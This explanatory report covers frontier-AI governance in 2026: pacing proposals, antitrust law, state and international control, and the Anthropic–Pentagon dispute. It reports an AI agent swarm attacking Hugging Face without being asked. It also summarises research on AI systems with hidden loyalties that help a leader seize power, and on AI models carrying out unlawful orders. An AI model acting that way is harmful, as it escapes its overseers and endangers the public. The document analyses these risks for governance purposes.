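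Sharing owners and a chip supplier doesn't prove that the companies act together. A common owner may want its investments to compete less, but it may also act against one of them, as Amazon seems to have done when it took the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards to the White House. A shared chip supplier has no obvious effect on whether a company would abuse its power. Google's stake in Anthropic is more worrying, because Google may be less willing to stand up to Anthropic if doing so could cost it money.

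Companies can also behave alike without any financial link. They all face the same pressure to release the next model first, and they hire from the same small group of researchers. They also use similar training methods, so a method that fails at one company may fail at others. Amodei has said that incidents of AI agents attacking outside systems have happened across the industry. No one can say whether the companies would act alike half the time or a tenth of the time, but they seem very unlikely to be fully independent.

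One response is to cut the ties by law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework from a Democratic member of Congress that would ban cross-ownership and shared board members. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, which would presumably force Google to split. The framework isn't yet a bill and doesn't define "AI company". Even if it became law, it wouldn't remove the competitive pressures the companies share.

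### The proposal to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei asked the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. People call this pacing. He did not ask companies to stop training models, and he expected progress to still seem fast.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was that in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he does not explain how he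 arrived at this forecast. That is a fair complaint about the timeline, but less so about the concern, since the attack did happen.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others.
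2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step would create joint control. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies considering such an agreement, describes what it might contain. The companies could agree that a model able to break into software at a certain rate must pass specified safety tests before its developer goes any further. They could also limit the computing power they use for training, or how much they use AI to improve AI. They would then decide together how fast to train, while each would still decide for itself about prices, customers and the values it builds into its models.

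*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said the same day that he agreed, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". The newsletter writer Alberto reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, was supportive too. But Altman firmly committed only to matching Anthropic on evaluators, and Musk's statement included no commitment. It is much easier to support slowing down in general than to agree on a particular limit.

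Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, says the talks seemed to be about cooperating on safety, not a broader agreement to slow development. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* adds that the three were reportedly working on an industry standards body, which Altman wanted to create without relying on the US government to lead.

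### The charge that this is a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit competition among themselves, usually to raise prices. David Sacks, President Trump's former chief adviser on AI, accused the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", as quoted in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

The critics have two harms in mind. The first is that the companies would compete less. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that frontier companies lose money because they must keep spending on the next model. If they all slowed down together, each could spend less without fear that a rival would overtake it. Amodei presents almost the same fact as an advantage when he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial position. Both descriptions can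 be true. A company is more likely to accept a safety rule that doesn't put it behind, but customers may have to wait longer for better products as a result.

The other harm is to newcomers. Townhall argues that audits are a fixed cost, which a large company can absorb and a startup can't. If an audit cost $50 million, for example, it would equal 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, but half the revenue of a startup with $100 million. Il Foglio describes the plan as a classic case of raising rivals' costs, because Anthropic accepts a burden voluntarily and then asks governments to impose it on everyone else. A rule that applied only above a very high level of computing power would spare most startups, but it would still apply to a challenger just as it became a serious rival.

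The American Conservative also offers historical parallels. During the Depression, the president of General Electric promoted trade associations that would keep prices high, and his plan influenced the National Recovery Administration, the agency through which the US government let industries coordinate. Railway cartels lobbied for published rates, partly because these made it easy to catch a member who secretly undercut the others. The railway case is more useful here because embedded evaluators would also make it easier to catch a company that broke an agreement, so they could help enforce either a safety pact or a cartel.

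Suspicion of Anthropic's motives cannot settle whether a safety agreement would do any good, because that depends on the agreement's effects and not on who profits from it. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that bootleggers and Baptists both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the bootleggers for profit and the Baptists on moral grounds. Il Foglio says that Anthropic plays both roles. The cartel charge is most useful for identifying what the agreement should exclude: prices, customers, wages and any limit that outlasts the danger.

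### Why not slow down alone?

Supporters of coordination reply that no company can usefully slow down alone. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that experts think a company that did so would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development.

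In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that a pause by one company would change which company led without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Such a pause could even do harm if the least careful company took the lead. In 2023 an open letter called on all AI companies to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused.

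A company can accept a delay on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done. Those delays lasted only weeks, though, and a company that waits for a year has much more to lose. It also has to guess what its rivals will do. If it thinks each of three rivals has an 80% chance of keeping a promise to wait, and that they decide independently, it should put the chance that all three keep it at 51%. If it raises its estimate for each rival to 95%, the chance that all three keep it rises to 86%.

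The embedded evaluators are meant to provide that confidence. According to Constantin, Anthropic's version would give them desks, badges and company laptops, and allow them to publish what they found. The right to publish is valuable because if a company could keep the findings secret, its rivals would again have to trust it.

Critics doubt that the evaluators would be independent. Amodei names METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as an example of a suitable evaluator. The American Conservative reports that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also reports that Anthropic will pay a second evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These ties don't show that anyone has softened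 a finding. But an inspector can't reassure rivals and the public unless they trust it, so the company it inspects shouldn't choose or pay it.

Independence between evaluators matters as well. If all four companies in the example relied on METR, a danger that METR missed would go undetected at all four. Using several evaluators with different methods would reduce this risk.

Evaluators also have a narrow task. They can check whether a company exceeded an agreed amount of computing power, but they might not notice if its executives had discussed prices with a competitor. They cannot stop a training run either. Amodei later asked for legislation that would let the government stop one, as Hot Air's hostile commentary *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) describes.

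### What US antitrust law allows

Antitrust law exists to protect competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, are illegal per se, so courts condemn them without asking whether they were justified.

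A coordinated pause is the hardest case because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell products for a while, which looks much like a restriction of output. If a court classified it as one, the companies could not defend it by showing that the danger was real.

AI companies might not win under the rule of reason either. Felstead cites a 1978 Supreme Court case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for the public. AI companies could reply that their risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them, and Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to that. But few company lawyers would want to rely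 on it, because private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

The companies' risk depends on how the pause is designed. Felstead examines four designs from a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities and a failed test leads to a pause.

| Design | What the companies commit to | Antitrust risk |
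|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing; each decides for itself under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with each other to commission tests, report failures and pause | High, because a court may treat it as a plain restriction of output |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, which tells each of them when to pause | Lower than for a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
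| Legal requirement | Obeying a law or regulation | None from obeying it |

A pause does little unless companies commit to it, tell each other about failures, check compliance and penalise cheating. Felstead observes that these same features would prove in court that an agreement exists. The legally safest design is one in which companies promise nothing, which is also the closest to the separate control they already have.

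Companies can reduce the legal risk by coordinating less. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow development together with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would find the second much easier to accept, but it would not commit the companies to slowing down.

The first lawsuit came within a week of the essay. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI, seeking triple damages and an order to stop. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the alleged harm is that slower development could hurt paying subscribers.

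Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. It doesn't claim that the executives' safety concerns are fake. It uses Amodei's remark that companies would need a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

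The public evidence that the companies agreed to slow down looks weak. Agreeing with an essay doesn't mean accepting a limit, and Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat competitors' tacit coordination as a violation. The private talks could matter more if they covered how fast each company would move. But even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation if lawyers respond by telling executives to stop discussing safety with each other.

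### Proposed exemptions

Amodei wants the government to mediate discussions between competitors or at least permit them, with a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Lehane says OpenAI doesn't need a waiver for its current talks. Both may be right, because warning a rival about a dangerous flaw carries much less legal risk than agreeing with that rival on how fast to train.

Several existing laws could serve as models, including the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses for companies that notify the government. The Act would probably protect joint safety testing but not a pause in development, because it excludes restrictions on output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to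 review.

Another law, from 2015, lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaching antitrust law. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed something similar for AI. Asianet Newsable reports that it would cover cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to steal data. According to Bloomberg's source, lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill. As described, the proposal would let companies warn each other but not agree to slow down.

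The enforcement agencies could also say more clearly which collaborations between competitors they will tolerate. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on the subject, which dated from 2000. AI Central reports that the agencies began asking in February 2026 what should replace them. Under the old guidelines, the agencies presumed that a collaboration was lawful if its members together had no more than 20% of the market, which would hardly help the largest AI companies. New guidelines could specifically cover safety work, although private plaintiffs could still sue.

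A broader exemption faces strong opposition. *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* (PYMNTS) reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies fear it would strengthen the largest firms. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the companies have approached both Congress and federal regulators, and that the administration is hostile to the request. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismisses the request as a ruse but still supports safety talks, with rules for how the companies conduct them.

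A US waiver would also leave the companies exposed to competition law abroad. Constantin explains that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only comparable protection for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability standards.

Felstead considers an act of Congress the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. If a law required every frontier developer to stop at a specified level of capability, obeying it would not be a conspiracy, and no company would have to trust its rivals' promises. The companies would also no longer control the pace, because Congress would choose the level and a public agency would presumably decide whether a company had reached it.

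## Does control by a government settle the question?

If Congress chose the level of capability at which every developer had to stop, the state would control one decision about advanced AI and companies would keep most of the others. Some people who call for government control mean only that, while others mean that officials should run the country's only frontier laboratory. Forms of government control differ in what a government could do with AI and in who could stop that government.

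### Degrees of state control

| Arrangement | What the state gains | What companies keep |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and testing | Knowledge of what models can do, and a say in the limits developers build in | The choice of what to train, sell and withdraw |
| Power to block a release | The right to keep a model off the market or order its withdrawal | Training, internal use, prices and profits |
| Purchase contracts | Use of a model for the state's own work, on terms both sides accept | All their other rights, including the right to turn the contract down |
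| Joint project with companies | A share of the decisions about training, access and custody of the parameters | The rest of those decisions, and usually some of the profits |
| Nationalisation | All six decision rights over any company it takes | Nothing at that company, though private rivals keep their own rights |
| One state-run project | All six rights, and the power to stop anyone else from training a comparable model | Work as contractors or suppliers |

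The table runs roughly from less state control to more, but purchase contracts don't fit well on that scale. Regulation gives a government power over AI companies, while a purchase gives it AI that it can use on other people. One government could block dangerous releases for years but use AI only to translate forms. Another could leave companies unregulated and buy their models to watch its own citizens. People who fear a state with advanced AI mostly fear the second kind of government.

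The power to block a release would not stop a company from using the model internally unless the law covered that too. Developers use new models internally before they sell them, so a company could still use a blocked model for research, including research on the next model.

A government may not need to own any company to have the only frontier AI project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the US president control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities, and compel companies to accept contracts that promote national defence. If the government used these powers to claim most of the country's AI computing, nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would still belong to their shareholders but would no longer decide much. People dispute whether a president could do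 this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

### The case for the state

Citizens of a democracy can vote out their government, a power that customers don't have over a company's chief executive. Between elections, citizens can also sue the government in courts it does not run.

A state can also bind every company in its territory, including one that would never have signed a voluntary pact. Only a state may lawfully use force to make people comply, so a careful company has no such power over a careless rival. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report from RAND, a research organisation, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing a model's parameters.

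Elections are slow, though. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI models had taken only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. That is one presidential term, so voters could elect a president before a change of that size and not vote for president again until after it. Courts can move faster, but they hear only the cases that people bring, and people can't easily challenge a programme they don't know about. Both checks also rely on soldiers and officials refusing to help a ruler ignore an election result or a court order.

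### A study of a single government project

Hastings-Woodhouse examines how to make the last arrangement in the table less dangerous. She imagines a single US project, directly controlled by the government, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. She takes no position on whether the government should create such a project.

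She conducted semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. In this kind of interview, the researcher prepares questions but can follow up on whatever the expert says. The interviews informed seven safety features:

1. Technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increase computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on a list of dangerous ones.
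2. Both technical staff and leaders can trigger an emergency pause, and the project must make a positive case that it is safe before each new stage.
3. A board of technical experts can approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model, with legal authority from Congress.
4. Internal auditors examine how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
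5. A geopolitics division follows the progress of rival countries and plans for crises, such as a theft of the parameters or a military threat.
6. A research team develops ways to verify that countries are keeping to any agreement that limits AI.
7. The board sets limits on how much authority AI systems get when they do AI research themselves.

The board matters most to the question of who could overrule whom, because the project's director could not train a new model without its consent. But someone has to appoint the board, and if the president could dismiss its members at will, they could block the director only as long as the president allowed it.

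The study cites precedents for some of its suggestions. In 1959 the United States set up a system called CRITIC to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials, and in its first year the delivery time fell from nine and a half hours to under one. This is good evidence that a government can get a warning to its leaders quickly, but not that they will act on it.

Expert interviews are a sensible way to collect ideas about what might go wrong with something nobody has built. They can't show that a safety feature would work, and they are weak evidence of what experts in general believe, since the researcher chooses whom to ask. The choice of experts may also have affected the list of features. People who work on AI safety think a lot about systems that escape human control, and most of the seven features deal with accidents or foreign rivals. In the study's summary of the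 features, a power grab inside the project appears only as one of the crises the geopolitics division would plan for. This is odd, because the division would presumably answer to the people who might seize power.

### Rulers without helpers

Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, addresses power grabs more directly. It examines in detail the danger, which Ball and Amodei also describe, that a ruler who replaces soldiers, officials and workers with AI no longer has to worry that they will refuse orders.

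Replacing officers with AI could make an unlawful order much more likely to succeed. Suppose such an order succeeds only if 100 officers all carry it out, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Now suppose copies of one AI model, which also has a 5% chance of refusing, replace all 100 officers. The copies have the same training, so they would probably all make the same choice. In that case, the order would succeed 95% of the time.

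Real officers are less independent than this. They watch one another, and many will go along with a coup they expect to succeed. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. AI systems could also refuse more reliably than people. A single model that refused unlawful orders 99.4% of the time would protect the public as well as the 100 officers do. The danger therefore depends less on automation than on who trains the model and whose orders it puts first.

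Of the three risk factors Forethought describes, the most visible is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. A head of state could argue, with some justification, that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief. If developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president, without specifying which comes first, the robots may carry out an illegal order. A war would make this more likely, because armies would be in a hurry and people would listen less to critics.

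An AI system might also appear to serve an army or a ministry while secretly working for somebody else. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to arrange this. Once AI systems do most AI research, a chief executive could have one generation of models pass a hidden loyalty on to the next, with few humans in a position to notice. In 2025 this would still have been very difficult, because it required a lot of technical work by staff who might have revealed it.

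The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. Developers have good reasons not to release a model that excels at hacking or weapons design, so the public would have weaker AI than the developer. If AI also replaced most of the researchers, perhaps only a few executives or officials would have the strongest systems. They could use these systems for political strategy, propaganda and finding loopholes in the constitution, even if the country had not automated any of its army.

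Company heads pose this danger as well as heads of state, though probably by different routes. A head of state has legal authority over the army and can ask for loyalty openly. A company head lacks that authority but controls the technology, so hidden loyalty and exclusive access are the easier options. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government tries to break up an AI monopoly, and the company's chief executive has his robots build an army of drones and takes over the country.

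A state-run project would combine both kinds of power. In another scenario, the official in charge of a single US project replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He secretly makes the military's new systems loyal to him too, and eventually overthrows the president. Nationalising AI to keep it from an ambitious executive would not help much if the government then put another ambitious person in charge. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

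### Safeguards against a coup

Forethought recommends that developers and governments write rules for the legitimate use of AI before the systems can help with a coup. The rules would, for example, require AI systems to follow the law and bar any one person from commanding enough military AI to seize power. Forethought says developers should then make the rules hard to evade through extensive testing, security that holds even against their own executives, and audits of models for hidden loyalties. To give more people the means to resist, it also suggests that developers share capable AI with auditors, legislators and, where it is safe, the public.

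Another suggestion is to build military systems with AI from several independent developers. In the invented example, if an order needs three independent models to comply and each refuses only 5% of the time, the order succeeds 86% of the time. If each refuses 90% of the time, the order succeeds 10% of the time with one model and 0.1% with three. Using several suppliers therefore helps a lot only if each model is already good at refusing.

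One objection is that all this depends on AI much more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, when Forethought published the report. Two of the risk factors also require governments or armies to use such AI widely, and an army could decline to automate that much. Forethought replies that competition between countries will push armies to automate, and that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when other forces stayed out. The second reply is stronger because it requires only partial automation.

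The rules are also hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, two officials may each claim that the law supports them, and an AI system would have to choose between them. Commanders may not want weapons that second-guess their orders. Very cautious rules would make AI less useful, which would give a leader an excuse to remove the rules.

A leader who wanted power badly enough might remove the safeguards anyway. Forethought accepts that a leader could remove some of them, but says others, such as the terms in a supplier's contract, could be removed only with someone else's consent. It adds that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. It also hopes leaders will support protections while none of them knows who will end up with the advantage. If so, protections would be much easier to agree on before one company or country has a clear lead.

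### Limits that AI companies propose

In June 2026, Amodei made four proposals for limiting what a state may do with AI. Autonomous weapons would have an off switch, and the government could not use them domestically. People facing government action would have access to AI as capable as the government's. The government also could not buy data that people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk for surveillance or policing, as current law allows it to do.

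Amodei also says developers could train the weapons themselves to recognise lawful oversight, with or without a switch held by a court. Ideally, he says, the ban would cover the police too, though he accepts that a country may need such weapons against a foreign enemy. He says the right to AI advice could build on existing law, such as the right to a lawyer.

If AI had replaced the soldiers who might refuse orders, a court's off switch would be valuable because a judge could use it without soldiers' help. But the executive branch would probably own the weapons and maintain the switch, so someone independent would have to keep checking that it worked.

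The right to equally capable AI does not guarantee equal help, because a government could run 10,000 copies of a model on a tax case while the taxpayer could afford only one. A rule to guarantee equal help would have to cover the amount of computing as well as the choice of model.

Amodei's proposals mostly need new laws, which would apply no matter which company supplied the AI. OpenAI, by contrast, has adopted its own principles for national security partnerships. It will support government uses that benefit people, give priority to partners who share its values, try to strengthen democratic institutions, and preserve human judgement and accountability. It says it will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement, or uses that evade the law or legal oversight.

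The definitions leave room for interpretation. The surveillance ban covers "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, so a government could argue that a programme it had authorised was acceptable. For the use of force, OpenAI requires people to make informed decisions about the conditions, including the type of target and where and how long the system operates, but doesn't require a human decision about every action. The principles allow some systems that help select targets, subject to closer scrutiny.

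OpenAI says that accountable democratic institutions, not a small group of private actors, should decide how governments use AI. But for its own models, its staff decide what counts as "appropriate" human judgement. It plans to build up precedents case by case, as courts do, but promises to share them only within the company, while court rulings are normally public. Its main sanction against a government is to suspend or end the partnership. To use that sanction, OpenAI has to know about a misuse, and it accepts that it may see little of what happens in highly sensitive settings.

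### Anthropic and the Department of War

A 2026 dispute tested what happens when a company refuses a use that a government wants. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that in January 2026 the department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

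ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* reports that the Defence Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to comply. He also proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Amodei refused the day before the deadline. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the department's new contract language had made "virtually no progress" on the two uses.

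The department's spokesman said that it had no interest in either use, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. If so, Anthropic's exceptions would have restricted the department very little. But the words "all lawful purposes" protect people only as well as the law does, and Amodei thinks the law on purchased data permits a great deal of surveillance. The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about who should judge a doubtful case. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* describes the department's position that a private vendor should not dictate how the department uses technology it has acquired.

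A good argument for the department's position is that a commander who relies on Claude in an operation needs to know that it won't refuse halfway through. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that judges should give more weight to the uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Voters can also replace the president who commands the army, but they can't replace Anthropic's board.

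The government went well beyond choosing another supplier. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even for civilian work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these measures. The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

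In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond. She agreed that the department was free to choose its own supplier. MeriTalk reports that she also saw a contradiction in the government calling Anthropic a security threat days after proposing to compel it to supply the military.

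In April, three appeals judges in Washington declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, they weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during a conflict. On 25 September, the same court ruled 2–1 for the department. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might change Claude to prevent uses the department considered authorised.

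The two rulings rest on different laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the law in the California case requires the supplier to have a bad motive, while the appeals majority read the other law as not requiring one. The majority pointed to a case in which Claude would not help researchers at a government agency, and to Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge did not think a contractor honestly and openly enforcing its restrictions was the kind of risk the law meant, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

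On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably grant one, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but it can't stop contractors from using Claude in the rest of their business.

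Anthropic could not make the department accept its limits on the two uses, and the department has not made Anthropic drop them. Each could only walk away, which is usually all that parties sharing control can do when they disagree. The consequences of walking away are unequal, however. Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million and part of its business with defence contractors, while the department can buy from another company. If that company accepts all lawful uses, Anthropic's limits will protect nobody from the department.

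Forethought had argued that contract terms make a good safeguard because a government cannot change them on its own. The government could not change them in this case, but it could still penalise the supplier for insisting on them. Other companies will have noticed this, even if Anthropic eventually wins both cases. The courts restrained the government, and the first order came less than four weeks after the formal designation. But the final judgment in California took nearly six months, which is a long time for a smaller company to survive without its customers.

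### The White House accord

Four days after the appeals ruling, Amodei signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September, with the president at the White House. Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Elon Musk for xAI also signed it. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that the accord provides for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks. It is voluntary and seems to have no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

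The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and to try to prevent their systems from hacking others in unintended ways. These terms, reported in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, respond to the incidents in which AI agents attacked outside companies. They do much less about concentrated power, because a model that a chief executive had secretly made loyal to himself would be working as its designer intended.

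On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. El Cronista names three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the defence under secretary for research and engineering, and the head of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump did not say what authority it would have, and nothing published at the time gave it a role in enforcing the accord.

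So nobody has the formal power to overrule anybody else. A company that ignores its auditor breaks a promise but no law, and Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. Congress did not vote on the accord. The force will deal with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations on the government's behalf, but nothing announced gives them a vote or a veto. This could change, since Clayton has said the force will look at existing law and consider what Congress could do. He cited finance, where regulators developed risk models with the industry.

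The government can put a lot of pressure on a company without an AI law. It did so with the supply-chain designation in March and the export order that took Fable 5 off the market in June. It can use such powers against one company at a time, and the company may not know beforehand what would lead the government to use them. A law on AI testing would impose more duties on developers than the accord does, but it would also protect them better, because a developer that had met the law's standard could prove it in court. Under the accord, a company that disagrees with the force about an audit has no such standard to cite, and the people on the other side come from agencies that buy the company's products and can investigate it.

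## Could several states control advanced AI together?

In June 2026 the US government could order Anthropic to cut off foreign users, but it could not give the same order to a company in Shanghai. No government has authority over every frontier developer or answers to everyone advanced AI will affect. Several states acting together could reach more developers and answer to more people. Altman and Pachocki, among others, want an international organisation, but its powers could vary widely.

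Most proposals copy an existing body. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, lists among the popular models the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and CERN, a particle physics laboratory that European states share. Another model is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. States could also agree on a treaty that limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

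| Design | Decision rights that members pool | Decision rights that each member keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate, like the IAEA | None, though members give inspectors access to their facilities | All of them, within whatever rules the inspectors check |
| Shared laboratory, like CERN | Training and custody of the laboratory's own models | All rights over its other AI projects |
| Jointly owned developer, like Intelsat | Training, custody, sale and profits | How to use the models it buys |
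| Treaty on pace | How fast to train, and when to stop | Custody, values, access and profits |

A real arrangement could combine these. A treaty on pace needs inspectors, for example, and a shared laboratory could have a monopoly.

### Inspecting data centres

The IAEA checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, but it doesn't run their reactors. If it finds a violation, it can't stop the state, but its board can report the state to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a punishment.

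Under *Article VII* of a draft treaty against superintelligence, inspectors would continuously check how members use the AI chips in declared data centres. They could use visits, tamper-proof cameras, devices on the chips, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare which computations they had run, and inspectors could rerun some of these at their own facility to check the declarations.

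Inspectors can catch a large deception by rerunning a small sample of the computing work a country declares. If a country hides a forbidden training run behind 500 false declarations, and inspectors rerun a random 1% of everything it declares, the chance that they miss all 500 is about 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. But the method works only for chips that inspectors know about.

Some uses of AI are harder to inspect than data centres. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects that regulating the details of AI in mobile devices such as weapons would be extremely difficult politically. This is plausible, since few armies would let a rival's inspectors examine their drones. He thinks near-term research and policy changes could make verification cheaper and less of a security risk.

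### A shared laboratory with a monopoly

CERN's members pay according to their national income, and each has one vote on its council. An AI laboratory run this way would give a share in a frontier project to countries that couldn't afford their own. But it would not restrain Google or a Chinese company.

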